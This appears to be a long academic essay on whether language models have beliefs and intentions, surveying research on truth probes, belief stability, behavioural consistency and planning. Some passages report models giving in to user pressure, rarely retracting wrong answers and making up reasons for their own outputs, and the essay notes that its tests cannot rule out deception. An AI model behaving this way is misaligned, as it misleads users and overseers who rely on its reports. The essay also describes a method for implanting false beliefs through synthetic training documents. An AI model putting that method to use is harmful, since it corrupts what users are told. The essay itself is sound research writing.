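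These models' probabilities are very rarely exactly coherent. In every model and subject, no more than 0.21 per cent of the pairs of statements satisfied all the constraints. But the typical correction needed was small, about 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities and 6.2 for word meanings. Since coherence comes in degrees, the size of the correction is more informative than the share of exactly coherent pairs. The stability scores could still be wrong, because even a small correction can move a probability across the threshold.

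To test whether stability affects behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired statements that a model believed with similar confidence but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then challenged its answer three times, as a disagreeing user might. For each subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 10 of the 12 models, but the differences were small. Across the 36 combinations of model and subject, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in 24. The measure counts both increases and decreases in confidence, so it doesn't show whether a model gave in to the challenges.

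Most of the conditions have no bearing on the belief. Supposing that Surat is in India is no reason to doubt that Oslo is in Norway, so a low score often means that something irrelevant disturbed the model's estimate. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the model revises beliefs in response to evidence. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that a false belief that resisted all counter-evidence would be very stable. A better test of belief would include some evidence that should change the model's estimate and some that should not.

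More basic beliefs also seem to be unstable under irrelevant pressure. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for commitments in science, history, geography, biology and mathematics that a person would hardly ever give up. Most of the models didn't maintain them. A person who was talked out of believing that the earth is round would still have believed it before, but if they agreed with whoever spoke last on every subject, we would start to doubt that they had any beliefs about these subjects.

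### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can also give a model a false belief and test how deeply the model holds it. This separates what is true from what the model takes to be true, which nearly always coincide in the test data for ordinary truth probes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events after the end of its training data. Others were false but conceivable claims about recent events, technical falsehoods (for example, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane), or obvious falsehoods, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

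They compared three ways of implanting a claim. The first was a persuasive prompt. The second, mechanistic editing, altered particular weights to replace one fact with another. For the third, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the claim is true, and trained Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The researchers then tested whether the model applied the claim in other tasks. One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the correct figure is 350°F). They asked the model to program a smart oven, to describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Both the prompted models and those trained on documents applied most of the false claims in tasks like these, but mechanistically edited models usually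 didn't.

The two successful methods, prompting and training on documents, produced different results when the researchers challenged the model directly. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Thinking for longer before answering made hardly any difference in Qwen3-32B. Models held the obvious falsehoods less firmly. One model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. On a dispositional account, this model is an in-between case, much like the man who drives towards the closed bridge.

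Judged by how the model uses them, the beliefs implanted through documents look fairly deep. Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted claims. Except for the most obvious falsehoods, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. So when what the model has learned differs from the truth, the probes follow what it has learned. One would expect this of a state that marks what the model takes to be true.

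But the probes gave similar readings for prompted models, which abandoned the same claims under pressure. Perhaps these models briefly believed the claims. It seems at least as likely that the probes detect what a model is accepting for the moment, which could include a supposition. Such a probe would give the same reading for someone who believed the bridge was closed and someone who had agreed to pretend it was. If so, a probe result without a test of robustness isn't enough to identify a belief.

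In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and searched for a direction that would expose the false ones. The one they found caught most of them, but missed all those about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. The direction was partly sensitive to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model might represent some implanted claims as suppositions. It was also sensitive to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. As the researchers say, a model can represent two claims differently without disbelieving either. Similarly, a person may believe one fact they learned at school and another from a strange pamphlet, and still remember where each came from.

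The experiment also does not rule out one of Levinstein and Herrmann's alternatives, that the internal state tracks what texts about cakes are likely to contain rather than what is true of cakes. Training on 40,000 documents gives the model evidence about both, so a state that tracked only the content of texts would pass many of these tests.

### Tracking truth in order to predict text

An objection to the whole search is that a network could track what is true without believing anything, just as a tide table can be accurate without having beliefs about tides. Tracking what is true helps the network predict text because much of what people write is true.

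Someone who raises this objection is asking why a means of predicting text should count as a belief. This differs from the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply to that simpler objection that evolution selected humans for reproducing, and we still have true beliefs about many things. Someone can accept their reply and still raise the present objection.

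There are clear cases in which researchers use "belief" for a state that serves prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) is about sequences from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random among unseen states, each producing some symbols more often than others. An ideal predictor keeps an estimate of the current state s, given all the symbols so far:

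η_t(s) = P(state at time t is s | x₁, …, x_t)

This estimate is called a belief state. The researchers gave ordinary language models sequences from 40 such processes. For each sequence, they trained a linear probe on 1,000 positions and tested it on 4,000 others. The probes recovered the belief states better than controls did, including controls for the possibility that a model tracks only next-symbol probabilities.

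The estimate resembles a belief in that it is about something outside the model's vocabulary, is fairly accurate, and changes with the evidence. But it seems too narrow to be a belief, since no one has shown that it is useful for anything except continuing the sequence. By contrast, a bookmaker who studies horses only to set odds still believes that a horse is lame, because they would also use this to advise a friend or decide whether to call a vet. Whether a truth-tracking state is a belief therefore depends less on why training produced it than on how many different uses it has.

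Whether a state counts as a belief also depends on whether it represents what is true or what someone in the text thinks. Suppose a story says that Mia left her keys in a drawer and her brother moved them to a shelf while she was out. To predict what Mia does next, a model has to track where she thinks the keys are as well as where they really are. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that many attention heads carry information about whether a claim is true in the story, and that a smaller group in the middle layers predicts what the main character believes with over 80 per cent accuracy. Steele and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, find that models keep the real value and the believed value in the same kind of slot, and that a separate routing mechanism selects which one the model uses. A probe might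 then find "drawer" in the slot without revealing whether the keys are there or Mia only thinks they are. In Fodor's terms, the slot would hold the content, and researchers would have to examine the routing to find anything like a belief box.

Evidence that a state guides what a model does about its own claims would count against the objection. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) studied when models retract wrong answers, which they seldom do even when they have the knowledge to correct themselves. Probes for whether the model treats an answer as correct predicted whether it would retract it, even when the probe's reading disagreed with the facts. Steering this state also changed the model's decisions. A false belief would have the same effect. But the state may be only a tendency to stand by an answer, which would affect retractions and nothing else.

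A more demanding experiment would combine several of these tests. Researchers could take a model with the implanted claim about cakes and intervene to lower the claim's mark of truth. If the mark belongs to a belief, the model should change the oven program it writes and the advice it gives bakeries, even though nobody has asked it about baking temperatures. It should still be able to write dialogue for a baker who believes 450°F is right. If the intervention also spoiled the baker's lines, the state would more likely be about what texts say than about what the model takes to be true.

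## Beliefs inferred from behaviour

Someone playing chess against a computer may expect it to move its queen because it "believes" that a bishop is threatening the queen and "wants" to keep her. Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. A person who takes this stance works out what the system ought to believe, given its information, and what it ought to want, given its purposes, and then expects it to act sensibly in light of both. One could also predict the program's moves from the physics of its chips, but the calculation would take much longer than the game.

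*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. Dennett went further in "True Believers" (1981), where he held that having beliefs is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in many situations. Elsewhere he compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A bus's centre of gravity isn't one of its parts, but the bus will tip over on a bend if its centre of gravity is too high.

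This stronger claim is interpretationism. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses a version from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which the beliefs and desires need only predict the system's actions "sufficiently well". This leaves open how accurate the predictions must be. Dennett was willing to say that even a thermostat has a few simple beliefs about the temperature of a room, so an interpretationist can attribute beliefs to a language model without equating it with a person.

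We can't observe other people's mental states. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, argue that we attribute them because doing so lets us predict what people will do without knowing anything about their neurons. They ask when it would be reasonable to do the same for language models.

### Starting from an answer

If you ask Claude for the capital of Spain, it answers "Madrid". In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that a theory of language models should begin with observations like the one that Claude understood this question and answered it. They then add that anyone who answers a question correctly usually knows the answer, and that anyone who knows something has beliefs. By steps of this kind, they conclude that language models have minds much like ours. They point out that we find out what other people know without scanning their brains,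 and they see no reason to demand more for Claude.

Cappelen and Dever defend the first observation by saying that humans are excellent detectors of mental states. But people also attribute mental states to things that have none. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers of a short film of moving triangles and a circle described a chase, with a bully and frightened victims. In the 1960s, users of Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding, although it did little more than turn their own statements into questions. Cappelen and Dever reply that the impression soon disappears with ELIZA but persists with current models. Freire and colleagues object that a better performance could simply make the illusion more convincing.

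Language models are trained to produce text like ours. We learned to recognise minds from creatures whose speech comes from having one, so a model that reproduces that speech would seem to have a mind whether or not it did. That impression is therefore weak evidence by itself. The model's behaviour in other tasks is better evidence, because if the impression were false, we would have no reason to expect the model to behave in those tasks as the supposed belief predicts.

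Cappelen and Dever also consider Adam, who agrees that Claude answered his question but denies that Claude knows the capital of Spain. They say that Adam has made the correct answer an unexplained fluke and has no reason to expect another. This doesn't follow, because we rightly expect correct answers about capitals from an encyclopedia, although it knows nothing. Adam has to explain Claude's success, but his explanation needn't mention knowledge. However, an encyclopedia can't be used to find which of two capitals would be nearer for a meeting unless somebody has printed the answer. The more questions of this kind Claude can answer, the less the comparison with an encyclopedia supports Adam's view.

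### Blockhead

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine now known as Blockhead. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could fit in, say, an hour. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. For that hour it converses as well as its programmers, but it only looks up stored replies. Most people conclude that it doesn't believe or understand anything.

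Blockhead is a counterexample to any theory on which having beliefs is just behaving in the right way. An interpretationist could accept that Blockhead has beliefs, but few people find that plausible. Dennett replied that nobody could build such a machine, because there are far too many possible conversations. That is true, but a theory of what belief is should also hold for machines that nobody can build. The remaining option is to require that the behaviour come from a suitable process, which gives up the idea that behaviour alone is enough.

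Cappelen and Dever avoid the problem because they treat behaviour only as evidence. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we suspect him. We already knew that an innocent person could be in that position, so the possibility doesn't make us less suspicious. A sceptic would have to identify something that Blockhead lacks and then show that language models lack it too.

The reply works only if we have some reason to think that language models aren't Blockheads. We do, since no model could store enough text to work by looking up what comes next. We learn this by counting possible texts rather than by probing the model, but it is still knowledge about what is inside the model. So behaviour is good evidence of belief partly because of what we know about the machinery behind it.

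### What a look inside can add

Cappelen and Dever doubt that studying the internals of models can reveal mental states. They imagine a person whose brain contains the rules of grammar but who normally talks by adapting remembered sentences. In idle moments the brain checks these shortcuts against the rules and corrects them. Someone who recorded the brain during speech would find only the shortcuts, although Cappelen and Dever think the person is following the rules. So researchers who fail to find steps of reasoning inside a model can't conclude that it isn't reasoning. Finding something isn't enough either, because researchers who work out which image most excites a unit in a network and call it a dog's snout have supplied that label themselves.

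Both warnings are fair, but neither shows that looking inside is useless. A longer recording would show the imagined brain checking its shortcuts, and researchers can test the label with an intervention. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that such findings, combined with further philosophical argument, could support conclusions about thought.

Friedman and Duede (2026) make a more moderate case for behaviour in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They start from Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and reason from this in court, without believing it or relying on it elsewhere. A belief stays much the same from one situation to another and responds to evidence, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. They argue that current probes are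 too coarse to distinguish the two. The results on implanted facts in the last section support this, since the probes gave similar readings for models that defended a false claim and models that soon abandoned it.

Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had studied the response by applying signals across the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish hunt that such broad signals come mostly from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompt, the instructions, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They think work on internals is worth pursuing, provided studies of behaviour guide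 it. Unlike Cappelen and Dever, they would largely set aside the question of whether models have mental states in the traditional sense.

### Stated probabilities and medical decisions

One way to test a stated belief is to see whether the agent acts on it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with four medical tasks in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. A model read a patient's details and stated the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, without seeing that number, it read the same details and either diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. Two tasks used real records, on heart disease and diabetes. The other two used artificial cases of feverish or crying children, generated from an expert's statistical model. The researchers ran each task's 200 cases five times.

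Write θ = 1 if the patient has the condition and θ = 0 if not, p for the stated probability and a for the action. The first condition is

Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p)

This means that once we know the stated probability, we learn nothing more from the action about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states 30 per cent for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the illness in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 are ill, but only 10 of the other 50, its decisions contain information about who is ill that its stated probabilities do not.

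The second condition requires choices to move with the stated probability. Let u(a, θ) be the value of an action in each case, and let d_a = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), which is how much better the action is if the patient is ill. Let q_a(p) be the probability of choosing a when the stated probability is p. Then, whenever p < p′,

Σ_a q_a(p) d_a ≤ Σ_a q_a(p′) d_a

As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. Without this condition, a model that gave random probabilities and acted at random would pass the test.

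The researchers allowed any values u that depend only on the action and the patient's condition, and they allowed some randomness in the choice. They proved that a model meets both conditions if and only if some roughly rational agent could hold the stated beliefs and behave the same way.

To measure failures of the first condition, they trained a separate program to predict who was ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the error by these percentages (a negative figure means that the predictions got worse):

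| Model | Heart | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 |

A more sensitive statistical test found some extra information in the actions in all 16 combinations. The average reduction was 15.2 per cent for Llama and between 4.9 and 6.2 per cent for the others. But a figure near zero isn't always a good result, because a model that gave every patient the same diagnosis would also score zero.

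For the second condition, they sorted the stated probabilities into five groups, from lowest to highest. They then gave the actions whatever relative values between 0 and 1 made the model look most consistent, and recorded the smallest rise from one group to the next. A negative result means that at least one step went the wrong way:

| Model | Heart | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
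| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.104 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.103 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.192 | 0.097 | 0.148 | 0.010 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.042 | 0.266 | −0.011 | 0.000 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above zero in nine combinations and entirely below zero only for Llama on fever. Llama's result for crying shows that a model can do well on one condition and poorly on another. Its choices followed its stated probabilities more steadily than in any other combination, but they also contained a good deal of information that the probabilities did not.

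Failing the first condition is evidence against the stated number, but not necessarily against the belief. If a model reports 30 per cent on one occasion and 40 on another, and acts on something in between, its action reveals more than either report. A model could also meet both conditions while always stating half of its real probability, because its reports would contain the same information and rise and fall with its choices. Yamin and colleagues therefore regard a pass as closer to failing to refute a report than to proving it, and say that their tests wouldn't rule out deliberate deception.

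### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder deal with unreliable reports by assuming that no single answer reveals a model's belief exactly. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the werewolves among them, and judged whether a given player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

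The study collected 16 answers for each case. Three reported how likely the event was, one of them as a numerical probability. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient, and 12 of these came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt told the model to screen anyone with at least a 20 per cent chance of disease, the second offered a bet that would win four points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise, and the third stated that missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary test. An agent that maximised its expected score would switch to screening or betting at a probability of 20 per cent in all three.

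They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. The stated probability equals z on average, with some random variation. When a prompt implies a threshold τ, the chance that the model acts is given by

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. The number β measures how sharply the model's choices change around the threshold, and α is a general tendency to act or not to act.

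For example, if α = 0, β = 4 and τ = 1/3, the threshold odds are 0.5. If z is 0.5, its odds are 1, twice the threshold odds. Raising this ratio to the power β gives odds of acting of 2⁴ = 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. If z is 0.2, its odds are 0.25, half the threshold odds, and the probability of acting is 1/17, or about 0.06. With β = 1, the same two beliefs would give probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33, so the model's choices would be much harder to predict.

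To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions to predict the reports. For highly capable models, the predictions put between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The strongest models nearly followed a rule of acting whenever z passed a fixed threshold, while weaker models became only slightly and irregularly more likely to act as z rose.

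In a harder test, they fitted the formula to two kinds of prompt and used it to make predictions for the third, or did the same with two of the three domains. For the most capable models, the predictions were accurate even when both the prompt and the domain were new. This is the most impressive result, because a program that had only learned how a model answers one type of question would have had no examples of the new type to work from.

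In the best models, the stated numerical probability alone accounted for over 90 per cent of the predictive success, so asking these models is a reasonable way to find out what they believe. Wording affected weaker models more. They often acted only at a higher z when the prompt presented the action as a bet. This could be risk aversion, but it means their choices don't follow directly from their stated probabilities and the rule in the prompt.

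The answers could also agree without a shared belief. A model might have 16 separate routines, one for each question, that are all good at judging kidney disease and agree because they respond to the same symptoms. Shared mistakes would help to distinguish the two explanations, and so would an intervention that changed one internal state and shifted all 16 answers together. In a further experiment by Smolin and Wilder, answers resembled each other more when they followed the same stretch of reasoning, which gives some support to a shared state.

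### How to rationalise anything

Suppose a model recommends screening for healthy patients but not for sick ones. We could say that it believes the healthy are sick, or that it knows who is sick and wants them to go without treatment. If we can choose any beliefs and desires, some combination will fit whatever the model does, so finding one that fits is no evidence that the model has those beliefs and desires.

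It is easy to see how this happens in the mathematics. Yamin and colleagues point out that if values could depend on every detail x of a case, we could set

u(a, θ, x) = 1 if a is what the model does in case x, and 0 otherwise

Smolin and Wilder let a model's values depend only on the action and the patient's condition. Without this restriction, any model could be described as doing exactly what it most wanted, with no need for beliefs about anybody's health. Representing the belief in each case by a single number, z, isn't much of a restriction either, because the digits of 0.1011 could just record that the model answered yes, no, yes and yes to four questions. Smolin and Wilder exclude such codes by requiring that a higher z always make the relevant action more likely. They also tried a second number for each case and more flexible curves, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

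The choice of restrictions affects which models pass. Yamin and colleagues' test would pass a model that reliably called sick patients healthy and healthy patients sick, because one can assign it a preference for wrong diagnoses. Smolin and Wilder's formula would not fit that model, because they decide in advance which action goes with a higher belief. This makes their test stricter, but it relies on an assumption about what the model is trying to do.

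Wilder, who worked on both studies, says in a blog post that he sees no way to avoid some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. He admits that no agent fully meets such standards, including people. Interpretationists must therefore decide how many lapses to excuse, since excusing all of them would let us rationalise any behaviour and excusing none would mean that nobody has beliefs. Testing on new prompts and new domains is a sensible compromise, because it fixes the interpretation first and then checks whether the model's behaviour fits it.

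### A belief or a useful description

A simple calculator for kidney disease might add up points for age, blood pressure and diabetes, convert the total into a probability, and compare this probability with a threshold the user enters. It would pass Smolin and Wilder's tests on kidney disease perfectly, because this probability determines all its answers, but few people would say that it believes anything about the patient.

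An interpretationist can answer that the calculator has at most a very thin belief, because it does so little else. The calculator can't explain the risk to the patient or change its estimate on learning that the blood sample came from someone else. That seems right, but it also means that success on 16 related questions isn't enough to show a richer belief. Smolin and Wilder describe single decisions of this type as a very limited part of what people use language models for. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

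Whether the sceptic is right depends on the theory of belief. An interpretationist should count the results as evidence that capable models have beliefs about these cases, but would want to see the same success over a wider range of behaviour. On Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, the results show that the models have some of the relevant dispositions. Fodor would say they show only that the models may contain a representational state worth looking for. They would still help him look for one, because a state that represented the patient's risk should vary with z.

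A useful description needn't be a fiction. Wilder notes that a system, such as a falling stone, can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. Gravity already explains the stone's fall, so saying that the stone believes it should be on the ground adds nothing. But attributing a degree of belief to a capable model lets us predict its answers to kinds of questions we have never asked it. Where these predictions succeed, the findings support more than calling the belief a useful description, but much less than saying the model has beliefs like ours.

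### Whether "as if" is enough

Many researchers worry that this way of talking misleads people. Freire and colleagues sort 21 concerns about anthropomorphism into five groups, covering knowledge, emotion, human agency, norms and institutions. They report studies in which people gave language models' answers to moral questions more credit than humans' answers. In other studies they report, frequent users were more inclined to think a model was conscious. They also cite critics who think it is dangerous to say that language models know things, because it misleads people about the models' limitations.

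These are reasons for concern, but they don't show how much of the trouble comes from words like "believes". In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and trusted its answer as he might trust a colleague's. But he had also assumed that ChatGPT was a kind of search engine, and a ban on mental vocabulary would not have corrected that assumption.

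Without the vocabulary of belief, we would also lose a useful distinction. If a chatbot tells a patient that nothing is wrong when something is, we want to know whether it made a mistake or deceived the patient. Smolin and Wilder point out that researchers need some notion of belief to tell these apart, because they define deception by what the model believes. There is now evidence that the beliefs attributed to a capable model predict its decisions about kidney screening. For a weak model, talking about beliefs is less useful and at least as likely to mislead people.

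A common compromise is to say that a model acts "as if" it believed something, which is how the two behavioural studies describe what they test. The phrase is accurate but less informative than it looks, because it applies both to a dry lawn that behaves as if it were thirsty and to a model whose belief predicts its answers to new questions. Interpretationists reject the contrast between acting as if one had a belief and having it. On their view, anything that acts as if it had a belief, reliably enough and in enough situations, has the belief.

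There is also little reason to think that the phrase protects the public. As Freire and colleagues observe, people may respond to a chatbot as though it had a human mind even when they know that it is a computer program. Their expectations mislead them. For example, they may expect a chatbot that "believes" a patient is ill to remember this next week or warn a doctor without being asked. It would be more useful to tell a hospital that, in the researchers' tests, a model's stated probability predicted its screening decisions, and that this result gives no assurance about the model's memory or whether it will raise the alarm.

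## What intention requires

A woman who intends to catch the early train sets an alarm, packs the night before and turns down an invitation to a late party, though she may still want to sleep in. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that a person's intentions, unlike their desires, should be consistent with one another. It isn't irrational for her to want both to catch the early train and to sleep in, but she would be making a mistake if she intended to do both.

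Donald Davidson explained intentional action by a desire and a belief that cause it. A woman goes to the station because she wants to be in town by nine and believes the train will get her there. If this account were complete, researchers who had found a model's beliefs and desires would not need to look for intentions as well. Michael Bratman replied that people often decide long before they act, and that the decision then affects their thinking. Having chosen the early train, the woman stops comparing it with the late one and works out how to wake up in time.

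### Predicting, aiming and intending

The woman may also predict that she will be tired on the train, without intending to be. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) illustrates the difference between predicting and intending with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective's mistake is in his list, but the shopper's mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing his list.

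This difference matters for language models because they produce text by predicting it. Some researchers use "intention" without making the distinction. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, applies the word to a model's whole internal state before it puts anything into words, and proposes measuring that state's entropy. Every model has an intention in this sense whenever it produces a word, so finding one is no evidence that the model has settled on a course of action.

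A model can also represent someone else's intention. Kwon (2026) found in *They Infer What You Meant* that models represent what a user is doing by sending a message more reliably than they act on it. For example, a user who shares a finished project may get a critique of the code. But even acting perfectly on the user's intention wouldn't make that intention the model's own, just as the detective can know what the shopper means to buy without meaning to buy anything.

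Intention requires more than goal-directed behaviour. A white blood cell pursues a bacterium and changes direction when the bacterium does, but it doesn't decide anything in advance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compared a model's route across a grid with the best possible routes. The model did worse on harder grids, but about equally well when the researchers changed a grid without making it harder. This is good evidence that the model was heading for the goal, but it could have done so one step at a time, without a plan.

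### Turning the conditions into tests

Bratman's account gives four conditions, and researchers could check each of them in a model:

| What an intention does | What to look for in a model |
|---|---|
| Settles what to do | Once the state forms, states for incompatible options stop affecting the output |
| Controls conduct | Changing the state changes the action as predicted |
| Resists reconsideration | The state survives irrelevant interruptions but not a good reason to change course |
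| Prompts reasoning about means | Changing the end changes the steps towards it, and the model looks for another step when one fails |

Anscombe thought an action is intentional if the question "why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. For example, a man is pumping water. When asked why, he says he is filling a house's water tank. When asked why he is doing that, he says he wants to poison the people who live there. If he didn't know the pump was squeaking, he can't give a reason for making it squeak, because he wasn't doing that intentionally. Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe themselves.

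A chatbot can give a reason for almost anything, including things it didn't do, so a plausible reason is weak evidence of an intention. A better test would change the supposed intention inside the model and see whether the stated reason changes along with the action. It would also need to rule out that the model is only guessing the reason from its own earlier text.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by researchers at Anthropic, reports an experiment of the second kind. They put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's earlier reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When they also added a representation of bread to the model's activations from before that reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word and to give a reason. So the answer depended partly on the model's earlier internal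 states, not only on the text. But the model made up the reason, since it had never chosen the word. The researchers also found this kind of awareness unreliable.

The model's wrong description of how it had added two numbers is a less serious problem for Anscombe's test than it seems, because she asks why someone is doing something, not how. Someone walking to the shop can know exactly why they are going without being able to say which muscles they are using.

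### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write most of the line and choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end.

They broke the activations down into features and traced which of them contributed to "rabbit". Important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" led to features for words that rhyme with "grab it", including "rabbit" and "habit", and these made the model more likely to end the line with those words. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed these features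 in other poems, or the model may not always plan.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote towards "habit" instead, which changed the middle of the line as well as the end. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For instance, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

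The state at the line break clearly meets Bratman's condition that an intention controls conduct. It also meets part of his condition about means, because the model chooses earlier words that lead up to the planned one. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would look for another way to reach the planned word if one were blocked, for example by a user who forbade the word "like".

The interventions worked only at the line break and had no effect at later words. This is weak evidence that the model resists reconsidering a plan, because the planning features were active only at the line break. There may have been nothing to reconsider at the later words, whereas a person who resists reconsidering a decision could still reopen it. The moonlight example also raises a doubt, because the model wrote a sensible line leading up to "green", which doesn't rhyme with "light". A poet who noticed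 this would probably drop the word. However, the intervention had bypassed whatever process normally selects a rhyme.

### Favouring a word without settling on it

The philosopher Iwan Williams asks how far states like these resemble intentions in his paper "Intention-like representations in language models?", which he explained in an interview with the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. He looks for five features that philosophers associate with intentions:

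1. Directive function: the state's job is to bring something about, not to describe how things are.
2. Distance in time: an intention can be about the next second or about retirement.
3. Abstraction: it can be as detailed as a dancer's next movement or as vague as getting a well-paid job.
4. Commitment: it selects one option and tends to persist.
5. Planning: it leads to further intentions about means and rules out incompatible ones.

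Besides the rhyming features, Williams considers function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues found in models continuing a pattern. For example, given "rich, poor, young, old, up", a model produces "down". The researchers extracted a vector that seemed to encode the task of giving opposites. When they added it while the model processed only the word "common", the model produced "rare". The vector specifies a kind of task but not the particular answer, so it is quite good evidence of abstraction. The rhyming features are better evidence of planning.

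Both kinds of state meet the requirement of commitment least well. At the line break, features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and both influence what follows. Williams says the model is biased towards one ending without being committed to it. By contrast, when a person prepares one movement, the brain suppresses competing movements.

The point is clearer if we write out the probability of the last word. Let s be the state at the line break, m the words in the middle of the line and w the last word. Then

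P(w | s) = Σ_m P(m | s) P(w | m, s)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes "His hunger was like a starving" 70 per cent of the time and "His hunger was a powerful" the other 30. The first leads to "rabbit" 95 per cent of the time and the second never does. At the line break, the probability of "rabbit" is then 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67. It becomes 0.95 or zero only after the model picks the middle words, so if anything settles the ending, it is the choice of those words. The line would end the same way every time if the system always took the most likely word, as it did in the carrot example, but that rule is a setting outside the network, and the competing features would still be active inside it.

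The rhyming state also may not have a directive function. When a model reads a user's poem, the same state could form at a line break as a prediction of the user's next rhyme. It might also help the model predict the middle of the line, since human poets choose words that lead up to their rhymes. The state would then resemble the detective's list. When the model writes the line itself, the prediction causes the words that make it true. J. David Velleman (1989) argued that an intention is roughly this kind of belief, one that makes itself true because the person who holds it wants it to be. On his view, the rhyming state might need only a suitable desire to count as an intention, but on Bratman's view it would still lack commitment.

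Williams concludes that these states resemble intentions in some respects and not in others, and that we may have to accept that mixed answer. This seems better than insisting on a yes or no. Friedman and Duede describe a stricter method, in which a state counts as an intention if it fits the standard role of an intention and not that of a belief or a desire. They doubt that researchers can safely apply it with present tools, which may miss how a state behaves in ordinary use. The evidence from verse gives their doubt some support, because couplets, unlike most writing, require a particular last word.

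### Planning in other models

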